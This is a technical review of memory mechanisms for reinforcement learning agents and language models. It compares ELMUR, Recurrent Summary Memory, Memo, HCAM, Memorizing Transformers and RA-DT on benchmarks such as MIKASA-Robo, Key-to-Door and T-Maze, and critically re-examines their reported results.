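The result for too few slots is hard to reconcile with the published update rule. Cherepanov and colleagues set $\lambda=0$ while they varied the number of slots, so a full slot should never change. RememberColor shows the cube in the first few steps, so the first slot should hold the cube's colour for the whole episode, and one slot should be enough. Perhaps the agent also needs something from later segments, such as what its arm was doing, or the code may apply $\lambda$ differently from the equation. The experiment supports giving ELMUR as many slots as the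 episode has segments, but doesn't show that the blending rule works with fewer.

The appendix settings follow this advice in the robot tasks:

| Task | Slots | Window (steps) | $\lambda$ | Half-life (steps) | Episode (steps) | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, longest test | 2 | 10 | 0.05 | 270 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| RememberColor | 256 | 20 | 0.40 | 6,900 | 60 | 3 |
| TakeItBack | 32 | 60 | 0.20 | 6,000 | 180 | 3 |

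In both robot tasks, the episode ends long before the bank is full, so the LRU rule only assigns a fresh slot to each segment and $\lambda$ has no effect. A bank that keeps one slot per segment must grow with the length of the episode, which a robot that runs all day could not sustain indefinitely.

### Robot tasks that need memory

RememberColor and TakeItBack come from MIKASA-Robo, a benchmark of 32 simulated tabletop tasks in 12 groups. Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (*Memory, Benchmark & Robots*, 2025) built it because existing memory tests consisted mostly of puzzles and navigation. The tasks test whether an agent can remember the properties of objects, positions and movements in space, the order of events, and several things at once.

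ELMUR controlled a seven-joint arm with a gripper, using images from a fixed camera and a wrist camera. For each task, it trained on 1,000 demonstrations from an expert policy with access to the full simulation state. The table gives the success rate over three training runs with 100 episodes each. The guessing column gives the score of an agent that always picks a cube at random, and the last baseline is a memoryless network that imitates the expert from the current images.

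| Task | Guessing | Decision Transformer | No memory | RATE | ELMUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RememberColor, 3 colours | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| RememberColor, 5 colours | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| RememberColor, 9 colours | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| RememberShape, 3 shapes | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| RememberShape, 5 shapes | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
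| RememberShape, 9 shapes | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| TakeItBack | – | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.78 |

ELMUR was clearly better than the others with three colours or shapes, but with five colours it did no better than guessing. With nine, it scored twice the guessing rate and still failed in more than three quarters of episodes. Cherepanov and colleagues describe its performance as stable when the number of distractors grows, but these scores contradict that. Lack of storage is unlikely to be the cause, since storing one colour out of nine takes little more than three bits and the bank has 256 slots of 128 numbers in each of four layers. The copied *ELMUR* instructions use the same settings for three, five and nine colours, so poor tuning may be part of the problem. With 1,000 demonstrations, learning to tell more colours apart may also be harder.

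The Decision Transformer's 0.01 with three colours is far below the guessing rate, so it must have failed at moving the arm, whatever it remembered. Two other tasks separate memory from movement more clearly. In both, the agent has to remember which cup hides a ball, then touch that cup (ShellGameTouch) or pick it up (ShellGamePick). RATE scored 0.92 for touching and 0.02 for picking up, while ELMUR scored 0.96 and 0.66. Both agents could remember the cup, so ELMUR's large lead in the second task comes mostly from better grasping.

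RememberColor is also a weak test of long-term memory. The cube has disappeared by step 5 and the agent sees the choice at step 10, both within ELMUR's 20-step window, so self-attention can connect them without the memory bank. The bank matters only if the arm is still moving toward a cube at step 20, when the next segment starts. The slot experiments are better evidence because they sometimes used segments as short as six steps, which put the choice after the first segment.

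Probes give better evidence that the bank holds the colour. Cherepanov and colleagues trained these small networks to predict the colour from the slots alone. Before the first write, the probes were right about a third of the time, as expected from random vectors. They were perfect on the first layer by step 5 and on the first three layers at step 10. A probe shows only that the information is there, though Cherepanov and colleagues see strong causal evidence of memory use in this and similar analyses. Replacing the slots with noise while the agent acts, as they did with RATE's tokens, would test whether the agent relies on that information.

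Cherepanov and colleagues report that ELMUR was best in 21 of the 23 tasks in which any method succeeded, but by the mean scores in their full results, it was best in 18. Its success rates over all 32 tasks sum to 9.24, about 70% more than RATE's 5.42. Every method scored 0.00 in the other nine tasks. These are the tasks that ask the agent to remember three to seven colours, in some cases in the right order. The benchmark therefore provides no evidence that ELMUR can remember several facts at once in a robot task.

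### POPGym, ViZDoom and speed

On POPGym's 48 tasks, ELMUR had the highest total score, 10.4, ahead of RATE at 9.5 and the imitation-trained LSTM at 9.0. It ranked first or tied for first on 24 tasks. But its lead over RATE and the LSTM comes from a single task, the hard version of Repeat First, where ELMUR scored 0.99, RATE 0.10 and the LSTM −0.50. (The RATE paper lists RATE's 0.10 under the medium version.) On the other 47 tasks, the totals were 9.42 for ELMUR, 9.44 for RATE and 9.46 for the LSTM. Repeat First suits ELMUR because the first slot keeps the first observation as long as no blending occurs.

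In ViZDoom-Two-Colors, ELMUR scored 55.3 and RATE 59.2. Cherepanov and colleagues call this a match within statistical uncertainty, but the difference is about 2.6 times its standard error, so RATE was probably better. Both RATE and the Decision Transformer scored higher here than in the RATE paper, so the setups probably differed. Memory did little harm on tasks that didn't require it. On simulated walking and running tasks, ELMUR averaged 76.4 on a normalised scale, between the Decision Transformer's 74.7 and RATE's 78.5.

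ELMUR took 6.8 milliseconds per step in the T-Maze, compared with 10.7 for the Decision Transformer, although it had slightly more parameters (2.1 million against 1.8 million). Cherepanov and colleagues attribute this to the short window and fixed-size bank, which keep the work per step constant however long the episode gets. RATE shares both features and took 7.2 milliseconds, which is within measurement error of ELMUR's time. The speedup therefore comes from processing short segments, and ELMUR's type of memory adds little time.

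## Recurrent Summary Memory: a fixed-size summary against growing memories

ELMUR worked best with one memory slot per segment, a setup in which the memory grows with the episode. The memory of Memo, the house-searching agent of Gupta and colleagues, also grows, but slowly, because the agent compresses each segment before storing it. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, by Wang, Xue and colleagues, proposes Recurrent Summary Memory (RSM), which keeps a summary of constant size however long the agent runs. Memo and RSM both learn by trial and error, and in both the training signal reaches the weights that write the memory. Comparing them therefore tests fairly directly whether a memory has to grow.

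### Learning a new task with fixed weights

Memo and RSM are agents for in-context reinforcement learning, a term *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses for agents that solve new tasks without changing their weights, by conditioning on context such as their own history in the task. One way to train such an agent is Algorithm Distillation, the starting point for *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (Ma, Zheng and Xiao, 2026). A transformer learns to predict the next action in recordings of another algorithm's whole learning process. Because the recorded actions get better over time, the transformer learns to improve as its context fills up. Memo and RSM instead practise on many tasks and collect reward over all their attempts at each one, so exploring early can increase their later reward.

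Both papers test agents on a task called Dark Key-to-Door. In Wang and colleagues' version, an invisible key and an invisible door are somewhere in a room of 8 × 8 cells. The agent sees its own position, whether it holds the key, and a clock. After at most 50 moves it returns to the start and tries again, with the key and door in the same places and its memory intact. A task lasts 500 steps, and the score is the number of times the agent reaches the door. Agents with a working memory succeed on about 15% of first attempts and more than 80% of ninth attempts.

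### Memo: one more summary after every segment

At the end of each segment, Memo feeds the transformer 32 learned vectors that prompt it for a summary. The outputs at those positions are the summary tokens. Memo then drops the segment's observations and gives the transformer the summary tokens from this and all earlier segments as input in later segments. A step can attend to all earlier summaries and to earlier steps of its own segment.

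Memo stores one token for every eight steps when its segments are 256 steps long. After 32,000 steps in a house, its cache took 51.8 MB, compared with 546.5 MB for a transformer that kept the full history, and each decision took 5.3 milliseconds instead of 10.1. Gupta and colleagues report that Memo's success rate was about 7.5% higher than the full-history transformer's.

Gupta and colleagues argue that a growing memory is easier to train. A summary from segment 1 stays unchanged, so the gradient from the loss in segment 100 reaches it in a single step of attention. If the agent rewrote a fixed-size memory after every segment, as the Recurrent Memory Transformer does, that gradient would have to pass through 99 rewrites and could vanish or explode on the way. They also built a fixed-size version of their agent. It lagged Memo by about 5% in success rate in the houses, and training became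 unstable with 128 memory tokens. In a long T-Maze, it took ten times as long as Memo to first reach a perfect score, and it never held that score for three checkpoints in a row.

However, Memo's performance in the houses peaked at about 10,000 steps, two and a half times the length of the episodes it trained on, and then declined. Gupta and colleagues also tried a version that, from step 6,000 on, kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, which is room for 24 summaries and one segment. This version, whose memory had stopped growing, held its performance and did better than the Memo that kept all its summaries. So beyond a certain length, the old summaries hurt performance more than they helped.

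### RSM: four tokens, overwritten every 32 steps

RSM works through the history in segments of 32 records. A record is a single token that holds the current observation, the previous action and the reward it brought. The transformer, which has three layers and a width of 256, sees 40 positions per segment:

1. Four positions hold the summary $Z_b$ from the previous segment.
2. The next 32 fill up with records as the agent acts. Each decision attends to the summary and to every record so far in the segment.
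3. When the segment is full, four learned query vectors, the same in every segment, take up the last positions. They attend to the old summary and all 32 records, and produce four outputs $W_b$.
4. A learned linear map $P$ turns these outputs into the new summary, $Z_{b+1}=P(W_b)$. RSM then discards the old summary and clears the 32 records.

The new summary has no direct link to the old one, so a fact survives only if the model copies it into every later summary, as with RATE's memory tokens.

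An agent with $L$ layers, width $d$, segments of $C$ records and $M$ summary tokens has to hold

$$4\left[Md+2L(C+2M)d\right]+12\ \text{bytes}$$

between decisions. The first term in the brackets is the summary, the second is the key-value cache for the current segment, each number takes four bytes, and the last 12 bytes are two counters. With the values above this is 4 × (1,024 + 61,440) + 12 = 249,868 bytes. Only 4,096 of them belong to the summary.

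A full-history transformer of the same shape adds 2 × 3 × 256 numbers, or 6,144 bytes, to its cache at every step, so its cache is larger than RSM's after 41 steps. After 4,000 steps it holds 24.58 MB, about a hundred times as much as RSM's. A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes 864,000 steps in a day, and the full-history cache would then need about 5.3 GB. Memo with four summary tokens per 32 steps grows one-eighth as fast and would reach roughly 0.66 GB in a day.

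### At the training horizon and far beyond it

Wang and colleagues gave every memory the same inputs, learning algorithm and 8 million steps of experience. They trained each one with three random seeds and tested it on 256 tasks it had not trained on. The tests included Key-to-Door, CountRecall, MazeRunner and the Passive T-Maze. In CountRecall, the agent is dealt 104 cards from four categories and must repeatedly report how many of one category have appeared. In MazeRunner, it has to reach three goals in a hidden maze while its controls are shuffled. Every memory solved the Passive T-Maze.

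They then ran the frozen agents for 4,000 steps, eight times the training horizon, in the same room or maze. The table gives doors or goals per 500 steps. One version of Memo trained with varying segment lengths, as Gupta and colleagues recommend, and the other with a fixed length. The sliding window is a transformer that attends to the last 40 records in each layer, the most that fit in RSM's budget.

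| Memory | Size after 4,000 steps | Key-to-Door, first 500 steps | Key-to-Door, last 500 of 4,000 | MazeRunner, last 500 of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSM | 249.9 KB | 29.1 | 46.0 | 26.6 |
| GRU | 3.1 KB | 29.6 | 40.6 | 19.1 |
| Memo, fixed segments | 3.24 MB | 26.8 | 31.4 | 2.8 |
| Full history | 24.58 MB | 27.4 | 28.2 | 0.8 |
| Memo, varying segments | 3.24 MB | 29.6 | 10.6 | 1.8 |
| Sliding window | 246.1 KB | 24.1 | 4.9 | 2.6 |
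| RSM trained without a carried summary | 249.9 KB | 2.0 | 2.9 | 19.2 |

Over the first 500 steps of Key-to-Door, RSM, the GRU and the growing memories are too close to rank. RSM scored 4.9 fewer doors than the GRU with one seed and 2.8 more with another. On the other tasks, no memory beat RSM by more than the margins Wang and colleagues had set, although Memo reached 86% of the goals in MazeRunner and RSM reached 80%. On CountRecall, RSM answered 98.9% of the questions correctly and the full-history transformer answered 99.8%.

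The ranking over the last 500 steps is very different. An agent that still remembers the room should score higher than in its first 500 steps, because it no longer has to search, and RSM and the GRU clearly did. The full-history transformer barely improved, and the Memo version with varying segments lost most of its score. The GRU came second with about an eightieth of RSM's memory. RSM beat it with all three seeds, by 1.6, 6.8 and 7.7 doors. The GRU's lead over the full-history transformer fits what Pleines and colleagues saw in their endless tasks, where a GRU overtook a transformer that had led in the finite ones.

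RSM and the GRU have an advantage here that has little to do with what they remember. RSM never attends to more than 40 positions and renumbers them in each segment, so its input has the same form at step 4,000 as at step 400. The growing memories have to process longer contexts than any they trained on. The sliding window always attends to 40 records, so its drop from 24.1 to 4.9 cannot be due to context length. But it numbers its records from the start of the task, and it never trained on a number above 500. Unfamiliar position numbers probably cause some of the growing memories' decline too.

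MazeRunner is also difficult because its training tasks contained only one attempt, so no agent had trained on later ones. When Wang and colleagues wiped Memo's memory before each attempt, the version with varying segments scored 22.2 in the last 500 steps instead of 1.8, because old summaries no longer hurt its performance. The full-history transformer stayed below one goal even with its memory wiped.

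The growing memories in this experiment were trained on 500 steps and didn't carry over to 4,000, but this doesn't mean that no growing memory can. ReLIC, which keeps its full history, still performed well at eight times its training horizon, and Gupta and colleagues found that further training on histories of 16,000 steps improved both Memo and their full-history agent in longer runs. A fixed-size memory does make it much easier to train on short tasks and deploy on long ones.

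Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different agent, which compresses older history into a fixed set of latent tokens and keeps the most recent steps exact. They tested it on a bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. The agent made 50 choices, went through a gap of useless steps with no reward, and then made 50 more choices on the same problem. The gap was 50 steps in training. With gaps of 100 and 200, the agent still matched the algorithm it had learned to imitate, while a transformer whose window covered the whole training sequence got substantially worse.

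### When the room changes

A long-running agent's memory will sometimes be out of date. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, point out that in a changing environment more context does not simply mean more evidence, because some of it describes conditions that no longer hold. They argue that average reward cannot show whether an agent copes with this, and that tests should measure its recovery after each change.

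Wang and colleagues ran such a test by moving the key and door every 500 steps without telling the agent or resetting its memory. With RSM, the agent reached 9.4 doors per new layout, and with any other memory it reached at most 1.9. In MazeRunner, the maze changed every 1,000 steps but the shuffled controls stayed the same. On the fourth maze, RSM scored 23.0, the GRU scored 16.1 and the growing memories scored less than 3.

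In Key-to-Door, RSM found the door at least once in 34% of the new layouts (between 22% and 48%, depending on the seed) and never in the rest. Its average of 9.4 doors across all new layouts therefore works out to about 28 in each layout where it found the door, nearly as many as in the first room.

The version trained without a carried summary found a door in 72% of the new layouts, more than twice as often as the version with one, though it could not use what it had found on the next attempt. The old summary seems to interfere with the new search, perhaps by sending the agent back to where the key used to be. Wang and colleagues did not identify which part of the summary is responsible. None of the training tasks included a change of layout, so RSM had no chance to learn when to ignore an outdated summary.

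### Clearing, transplanting and blocking the summary

RATE's Atari results showed that a high score is weak evidence that an agent uses its memory. Wang and colleagues therefore changed the summary inside trained agents, without changing the weights, and observed how their behaviour changed.

They first reset the summary to its initial value at the end of every segment. This removed the summary's benefit on every task and seed. On CountRecall the agent did much worse than the version trained without a carried summary, so it had come to rely on the summary and had no fallback strategy. In the T-Maze its success rate fell to that of an agent that always turns the same way.

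Clearing shows that the agent needs the summary, but almost any damage to a network lowers its score. Transplanting a summary from another task gives stronger evidence that the agent uses the contents, because general damage wouldn't produce the specific errors that the other task predicts. At the end of one segment, Wang and colleagues replaced an agent's summary with one that the same network had written at the same point of another task. The transplanted summary was a normal input, but its contents were wrong for the agent's room. On the next attempt, the agent went to the other room's key position first far more often than it otherwise would, and for the rest of the task it opened fewer doors than an agent whose summary they had cleared. On CountRecall, it gave the correct counts for the other stream of cards until the next rewrite, and then its answers moved partway back toward its own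 stream.

The third intervention kept the summary in place but limited the agent's access to it. Wang and colleagues subtracted a number $\beta$ from the attention scores of the four summary tokens. The agent's score on Key-to-Door fell as $\beta$ grew, and with an infinite $\beta$, which gives the tokens zero weight, the agent did no better than the version without a carried summary. Blocking the earlier records of the current segment lowered the score about as much, so the agent depends on both the summary and those records.

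They also trained probes, as in the ELMUR experiments. A linear probe could read all four card counts from the summary almost perfectly, the key's position well, and the door's position less well.

### Adding to the summary or replacing it

Many recurrent designs add new information to the old memory, which keeps the old contents by default and gives gradients a direct path back through time. Wang and colleagues tested this with a version of RSM called RSM-R, which uses $Z_{b+1}=Z_b+P(W_b)$. RSM-R performed about as well as RSM at the training horizon and over 4,000 steps in one Key-to-Door room, where it scored 45.2 against 46.0. In the repeated maze, however, it fell to 5.0 goals against RSM's 26.6, and when the maze changed, it was down to 0.4 by the fourth maze.

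Such a fault can stay hidden in training. Suppose each write adds a vector of length 1 that points mostly in a random direction but has a component of 0.1 in a fixed direction. After $b$ writes, the random parts have a combined length of about $\sqrt b$, because they partly cancel, and the constant parts have a combined length of $0.1\,b$. A 500-step training task has 15 writes, so the random part has length 3.9 and the constant part 1.5. A 4,000-step run has about 125 writes, and the lengths become 11.2 and 12.5. The constant part is now the larger of the two, and the network has to read a summary vector much longer than any in training.

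Overwriting prevents this because of the layer normalisation at the end of the transformer. It keeps each output vector within a fixed length, and the linear map $P$ can stretch it only by a fixed factor. If $\nu$ is the greatest length that can result, then for every summary vector $j$

$$\|Z_b[j]\|\le\nu\ \text{(overwriting)},\qquad \|Z_b[j]\|\le\|Z_0[j]\|+b\,\nu\ \text{(adding)}.$$

The second bound only allows growth, but measurements in the repeated maze show that it happened. RSM-R's summaries moved steadily in one direction until they were tens of times longer than RSM's. When Wang and colleagues wiped the memory before each attempt, RSM-R's score held at 21.2, so the problem comes from what it carries over between attempts, although they do not identify the drift as the cause.

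The early LSTM had the same weakness. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000), in *Learning to Forget*, observed that its internal state may grow indefinitely on a continuous stream of input and eventually cause the network to break down. They added a forget gate, which lets the network learn when to reset itself.

A gate might also improve on plain overwriting, though the evidence is mixed. Ma and colleagues compared four ways of updating their latent tokens in Darkroom, a simpler relative of Key-to-Door. A GRU-style gate gave a higher median reward and less variation between runs than replacing the tokens. In RATE's T-Maze, however, a GRU did worse than no valve. Wang and colleagues did not try a gate.

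### How little the summary has to hold

On Key-to-Door, the length of the summary hardly mattered. Over the last 500 steps, RSM scored 45.3 with one token, 46.0 with four, 45.3 with eight and 45.9 with sixteen. The task requires little memory. A key and a door in a room of 64 cells can be arranged in about 4,000 ways, which takes 12 bits to record, and a single token has 256 numbers. CountRecall requires only four running counts. As with RATE and ELMUR, the experiments are a weak test of how much the memory can hold.

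In theory, a fixed-size summary must be too small for some tasks. Zhao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that repeatedly corrects its estimate of how much reward a given policy will earn, using a set of observed steps. If a linear map has to recover these estimates from the compressed context, exact recovery requires a minimum context size. This minimum equals the number of independent directions that the repeated corrections generate, so it depends on the observed steps. Approximate recovery can need much less context. In one of their tasks, a context accurate to within 0.01 was 88.7% smaller than the statistics that the exact method stores.

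### What it takes to train the summary

RSM's training replays whole tasks and sends gradients back through every rewrite of the summary. To measure the effect of these gradients, Wang and colleagues detached the summary at every segment boundary on CountRecall. No later loss could then reach the write step, so the write queries and the map $P$ received no training signal, as with ELMUR's detached memory. Accuracy fell from 0.989 to 0.914. It was 0.680 with no carried summary, so the detached version kept about three quarters of the benefit of carrying one. But a CountRecall task has only three rewrites, and accuracy could well fall further over dozens.

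An agent needs 249,868 bytes while it acts, but training it with full gradients takes memory that grows with the length of the task, because backpropagation runs through every segment. Wang and colleagues trained on no more than 500 steps, and learning a dependence that only shows up after 50,000 steps would take far more memory.

RSM also learned slowly. On Key-to-Door it took between 4.4 and 5.2 million steps to reach 20 doors per task, while every other memory that got there needed at most 3.6 million. Gupta and colleagues found similarly slow learning in their fixed-size version of Memo. A likely reason is that the gradient has to travel a long path back through the rewrites of the summary. Wang and colleagues suggest sending gradients through only the most recent summaries. Ma and colleagues already do this with their latent tokens, but still name unstable training through a recurrent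 memory as their agent's main limitation.

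## Storing the past and looking it up: hierarchical chunk memory and retrieval

RSM must select what to keep every 32 steps, long before it is clear what later decisions will need. An agent can postpone that selection by storing its full past and searching it whenever it acts. The search must take little compute, because comparing the current step with every stored step is the full attention that a short window avoids. ELMUR can read all its slots only because each bank is small.

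*Towards mental time travel* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2021) introduced Hierarchical Chunk Attention Memory (HCAM) for reinforcement learning agents. HCAM divides an agent's past into chunks, uses a short key for each chunk to find the relevant ones, and then attends to every step inside them.

### One search over 10,000 steps

Each transformer layer keeps ordinary attention over a short recent window and adds an HCAM block with its own store. The block works in four steps:

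1. It collects the layer's input vectors until they fill a chunk, which took 16 or 32 steps in most experiments. It stores them in order, along with their average, which serves as the chunk's key.
2. At each new step, it compares a query with all the chunk keys. A softmax turns the scores into a relevance $R_i$ for each chunk.
3. It selects the $k$ chunks with the highest relevance and runs ordinary attention inside each.
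4. It multiplies each result by the chunk's relevance and adds them up.

$$R=\mathrm{softmax}\big(Q(x)\cdot S\big),\qquad \text{output}=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top-}k}R_i\;\mathrm{MHA}(x,\,C_i)$$

Here $x$ is the current input, $S$ holds the keys, $C_i$ is the content of chunk $i$, and MHA is multi-head attention. Gradients don't pass through the all-or-nothing choice of chunks, but the factor $R_i$ still lets training strengthen the match between a query and a chunk that helped.

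With $N$ chunks of $C$ steps, each new step needs $N+kC$ comparisons instead of $NC$. For a history of 10,000 steps, the numbers per head and layer are:

| Search | Keys | Steps inside chunks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | – | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chunks of 100, best one | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Chunks of 100, best eight | 100 | 800 | 900 |
| Chunks of 16, best eight | 625 | 128 | 753 |

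If the agent opens only one chunk, a chunk length of 100 requires the least computation for a 10,000-step history, because the total is smallest when the chunk length is the square root of the history length. Chunking doesn't reduce memory use. With HCAM's four layers and a width of 512, the stored vectors take up about 82 MB at four bytes per number, and the keys add about 1%.

Averaging gives a crude key because it dilutes the cue. Suppose the step with the cue scores 20 against the query, while all other steps score randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 1. In a chunk of 100 steps, the cue raises the key's score by 0.2, and the keys' scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, about eight of the 99 other chunks would score higher, so the agent could easily miss the cue. In a chunk of 16, the cue adds 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so hardly any of the 624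 other chunks would score higher. Lampinen and colleagues call averaging a relatively naive way to summarise a chunk and suggest learning the summary instead.

Language models have since adopted this two-stage search under the name Mixture of Block Attention (MoBA), and research on it confirms that the keys matter. Xiao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Mixture of Block Attention*, found that performance depends critically on telling relevant blocks from irrelevant ones. With smaller blocks and better keys, their models matched models with full attention. Shi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Mixture of Block Attention*, replaced the fixed $k$ with a score threshold, so each query opens as many blocks as it needs. The threshold and changes to how the chip schedules the work made text generation 1.20 to 1.60 times faster, and the mean score on the long-context test RULER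 rose slightly, from 74.42 to 75.28.

### Dances, boxes and new words

Lampinen and colleagues compared HCAM with a gated Transformer-XL (GTrXL) and an LSTM. In the ballet task, up to eight dancers each perform a 16-step dance, with a pause between dances. The agent must then go to the dancer who performed a particular dance, such as a circle. No single step identifies a dance, so the agent has to recall a whole sequence. In the object task, three objects each jump out of a box and go back in, and the agent later has to find one of them. In the word task, the agent learns the names of three objects, completes unrelated tasks, and then has to pick up an object by name.

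| Test (success in %) | HCAM | Transformer-XL | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballet, 2 dances, 16-step pauses | 99.8 | 96.9 | 97.4 |
| Ballet, 8 dances, 16-step pauses | 98.1 | 65.7 | 25.2 |
| Ballet, 8 dances, 48-step pauses | 97.2 | 49.2 | 29.7 |
| Objects, no delay | 96.7 | 82.2 | 33.2 |
| Objects, 30-second delays | 91.7 | 46.1 | 34.8 |
| Words, 10 distractor tasks | 93.0 | 76.7 | 21.0 |
| Words learned four episodes earlier | 82.8 | 49.3 | 19.8 |

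In the second row, the task has eight dances with 16-step pauses and takes about 240 steps. All of it fits within Transformer-XL's attention window, so truncation does not explain the gap. The Transformer-XL agent could attend to the right dance but often failed to use it.

To test whether attending to fewer steps would be enough, Lampinen and colleagues restricted Transformer-XL to its 16 best-matching single steps. It did no better on the ballet and failed to learn the word task, so grouping steps into sequences seems to matter, at least for events that unfold over time. HCAM could learn the shorter tasks with one open chunk per layer, but it needed at least four for the object task with long delays. HCAM also ran about 30 to 40% faster than the gated Transformer-XL.

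The word task tested how far HCAM generalises. In training, the agents had faced at most two distractor tasks and had never needed a word from an earlier episode. Agents with HCAM still recalled words from earlier episodes. When they were tested on a word, all four HCAM layers attended more strongly to the chunk where the agent had learned it.

Shortly before publication, Lampinen and colleagues found a bug that had given HCAM a much longer local attention window than intended in three task families. With the bug fixed, HCAM generalised somewhat worse on the word task, though still much better than the baselines. The table shows the corrected results, but most of the supplementary experiments, including those on chunk size, the number of open chunks and sparse Transformer-XL, used the longer window.

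HCAM also needed a reconstruction objective to learn what to store, because gradients stop at the store, as in Transformer-XL, and rewards are rare. The agents had to reconstruct both the image and the instruction. The transformer in Memory Gym needed a reconstruction objective too. Without it, HCAM stayed near chance on the ballet task and below chance on the word task. With it, HCAM reached 97.0% on Passive Visual Match. The transformers of Ni and colleagues stayed close to chance on long episodes of that task, although the two setups differed.

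### Looking up single tokens

Wu, Rabe and colleagues (2022), in *Memorizing Transformers*, took a simpler approach for language models, with no chunks or summaries. Their 12-layer model reads a document in pieces of 512 tokens, and one layer near the top stores the keys and values it has already computed. For each new token, every attention head retrieves the 32 stored keys that best match its query and attends to those alone. The layer then mixes this result $V_m$ with the result $V_c$ of ordinary attention over recent text:

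$$V=g\,V_m+(1-g)\,V_c$$

where $g$ is a learned number between 0 and 1 for each head. Most heads came to rely almost entirely on the store.

Nearest-neighbour search is a standard problem with fast approximate methods. Wu, Rabe and colleagues used one that finds about 90% of the true best matches, and less accurate searches did not noticeably hurt the model. A store of 8,192 tokens raised the time per training step from 0.2 to 0.25 seconds, and one of 65,000 tokens raised it to 0.6 seconds.

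The smaller store reduced perplexity on books from 13.71 to 12.29 and on computer code from 3.05 to 2.09. A store of 1,536 tokens worked almost as well as lengthening the ordinary context from 512 to 2,048. Most of the improvement came from a small share of tokens, typically rare names first used far back in the text. In eight of ten cases where the model had to predict the name of a lemma in a formal proof, it looked up the body of that lemma.

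No gradient flows into this store either, but the model still learns to write to it because the keys and values come from the same matrices that the layer uses for recent text. The prediction error on every token trains those matrices.

Stored keys become stale as training changes the weights. Training from scratch with a very large store was sometimes worse than starting with 8,192 tokens and enlarging the store later. Perplexity on mathematics papers fell from 2.37 to 2.26 after one such enlargement to 262,000 tokens. These results are for text prediction, where each token provides a training signal, so they may not carry over to an agent that gets one reward per episode.

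### Fetching earlier attempts

*Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (Schmied, Paischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent, RA-DT, that uses a searchable store to help it learn a new task from its own earlier attempts. RA-DT has a context of 50 steps, while the comparison agents had contexts of two whole episodes, or 200 to 2,000 steps.

RA-DT cuts finished episodes into pieces. The key of a piece is a vector that represents 50 steps, and its content is those steps plus the 50 that followed, so a match also shows what happened next. To compute the vectors, RA-DT uses either a Decision Transformer trained on similar tasks or BERT, without any training on such tasks. At each step it encodes its recent context in the same way and finds the pieces with the highest cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It then ranks these candidates by

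$$s=s_{\text{rel}}+\alpha\,s_{\text{u}}$$

where $s_{\text{rel}}$ is the similarity and $s_{\text{u}}$ the usefulness, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. When the trained agent runs, usefulness is the total reward of the episode the piece came from. With $\alpha=1$, a piece with similarity 0.9 from a failed attempt scores 0.9, and one with similarity 0.6 from the best attempt scores 1.6. During training, usefulness is 1 if the piece comes from the same task and 0 otherwise. Without this term in training, performance declined.

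Schmied and colleagues tested RA-DT on Dark-Room, where the agent must find an invisible goal over 40 attempts. RA-DT had the highest reward in all three room sizes and came close to the optimum in the smallest, while a plain Decision Transformer did not improve across attempts. In the largest room, RA-DT trained almost seven times faster than the agents with long contexts. In randomly generated mazes, only RA-DT improved over 30 attempts, but its reward reached only about 0.4 in new mazes, compared with 0.65 in training mazes. On robot control and video games, RA-DT scored higher than the other methods on unseen tasks, but no method improved with repeated attempts. Schmied and colleagues therefore leave open whether such agents learn to learn or mostly copy from their context.

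RA-DT adds an episode to the store only after the episode ends, so it can retrieve earlier episodes but not the earlier part of the current one. In a T-Maze with a new cue in each episode and a corridor longer than 50 steps, it would lose the cue just as a Decision Transformer does.

### Keeping the store small

HCAM has to hold every step in memory, relevant or not, which Lampinen and colleagues consider feasible for tens of thousands of steps. The search also slows down as the number of keys grows. Lampinen's group suggested grouping chunks into larger chunks, which would shorten the search but not stop the store from growing. *Block Sparse Attention with Log-Linear Complexity* (2026) does something similar for language models, arranging the keys in a hierarchy whose number of levels grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. In a history of one million steps with chunks of 100,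 a search with one level of keys compares 10,000 keys and then 100 steps. Adding a level of keys for groups of 100 chunks cuts this to 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 comparisons, but the search has to pick the right group and the right chunk to find the right step.

Memorizing Transformers limit the size of the store by dropping the oldest entries, so they still lose information, but from further back. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies irreversible loss and biased retrieval as the main risks of rules for adding and removing entries.

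Nangue Tasse and colleagues instead train the agent to choose, at every step, both an action in the environment and an observation to remove from its small memory. The same reward trains both choices. After training in a Passive T-Maze of length 16, an agent with room for two observations solved one of length one million in every test. An agent that kept the latest 16 observations solved the training maze but failed in the long one. The learned memory probably generalises so well because the network receives the same inputs in the long corridor as in the short one.

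In a simulated robot-arm task, the target position changed every 50 steps and was visible for only two of them. An agent that stored four observations learned the task better than one that stored all 50, and it still remembered the target after a million steps.

Learning what to drop is a credit assignment problem, because an agent that discards the cue from the start of a maze loses reward only at the junction. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that agents made more memory errors in longer mazes.

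### Similar is not the same as useful

Similarity search can also miss a fact that is in the store. *Jetriever* (2026) describes cases in which the decisive memory and the question share neither words nor topic. For example, a note that a guest is allergic to nuts should affect the answer to a request for a pesto recipe. *Jetriever* also reports that similarity search is hard to beat when the two do share words. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that even a relevant memory may not help at a particular moment, because it may repeat what the agent already knows or distract it.

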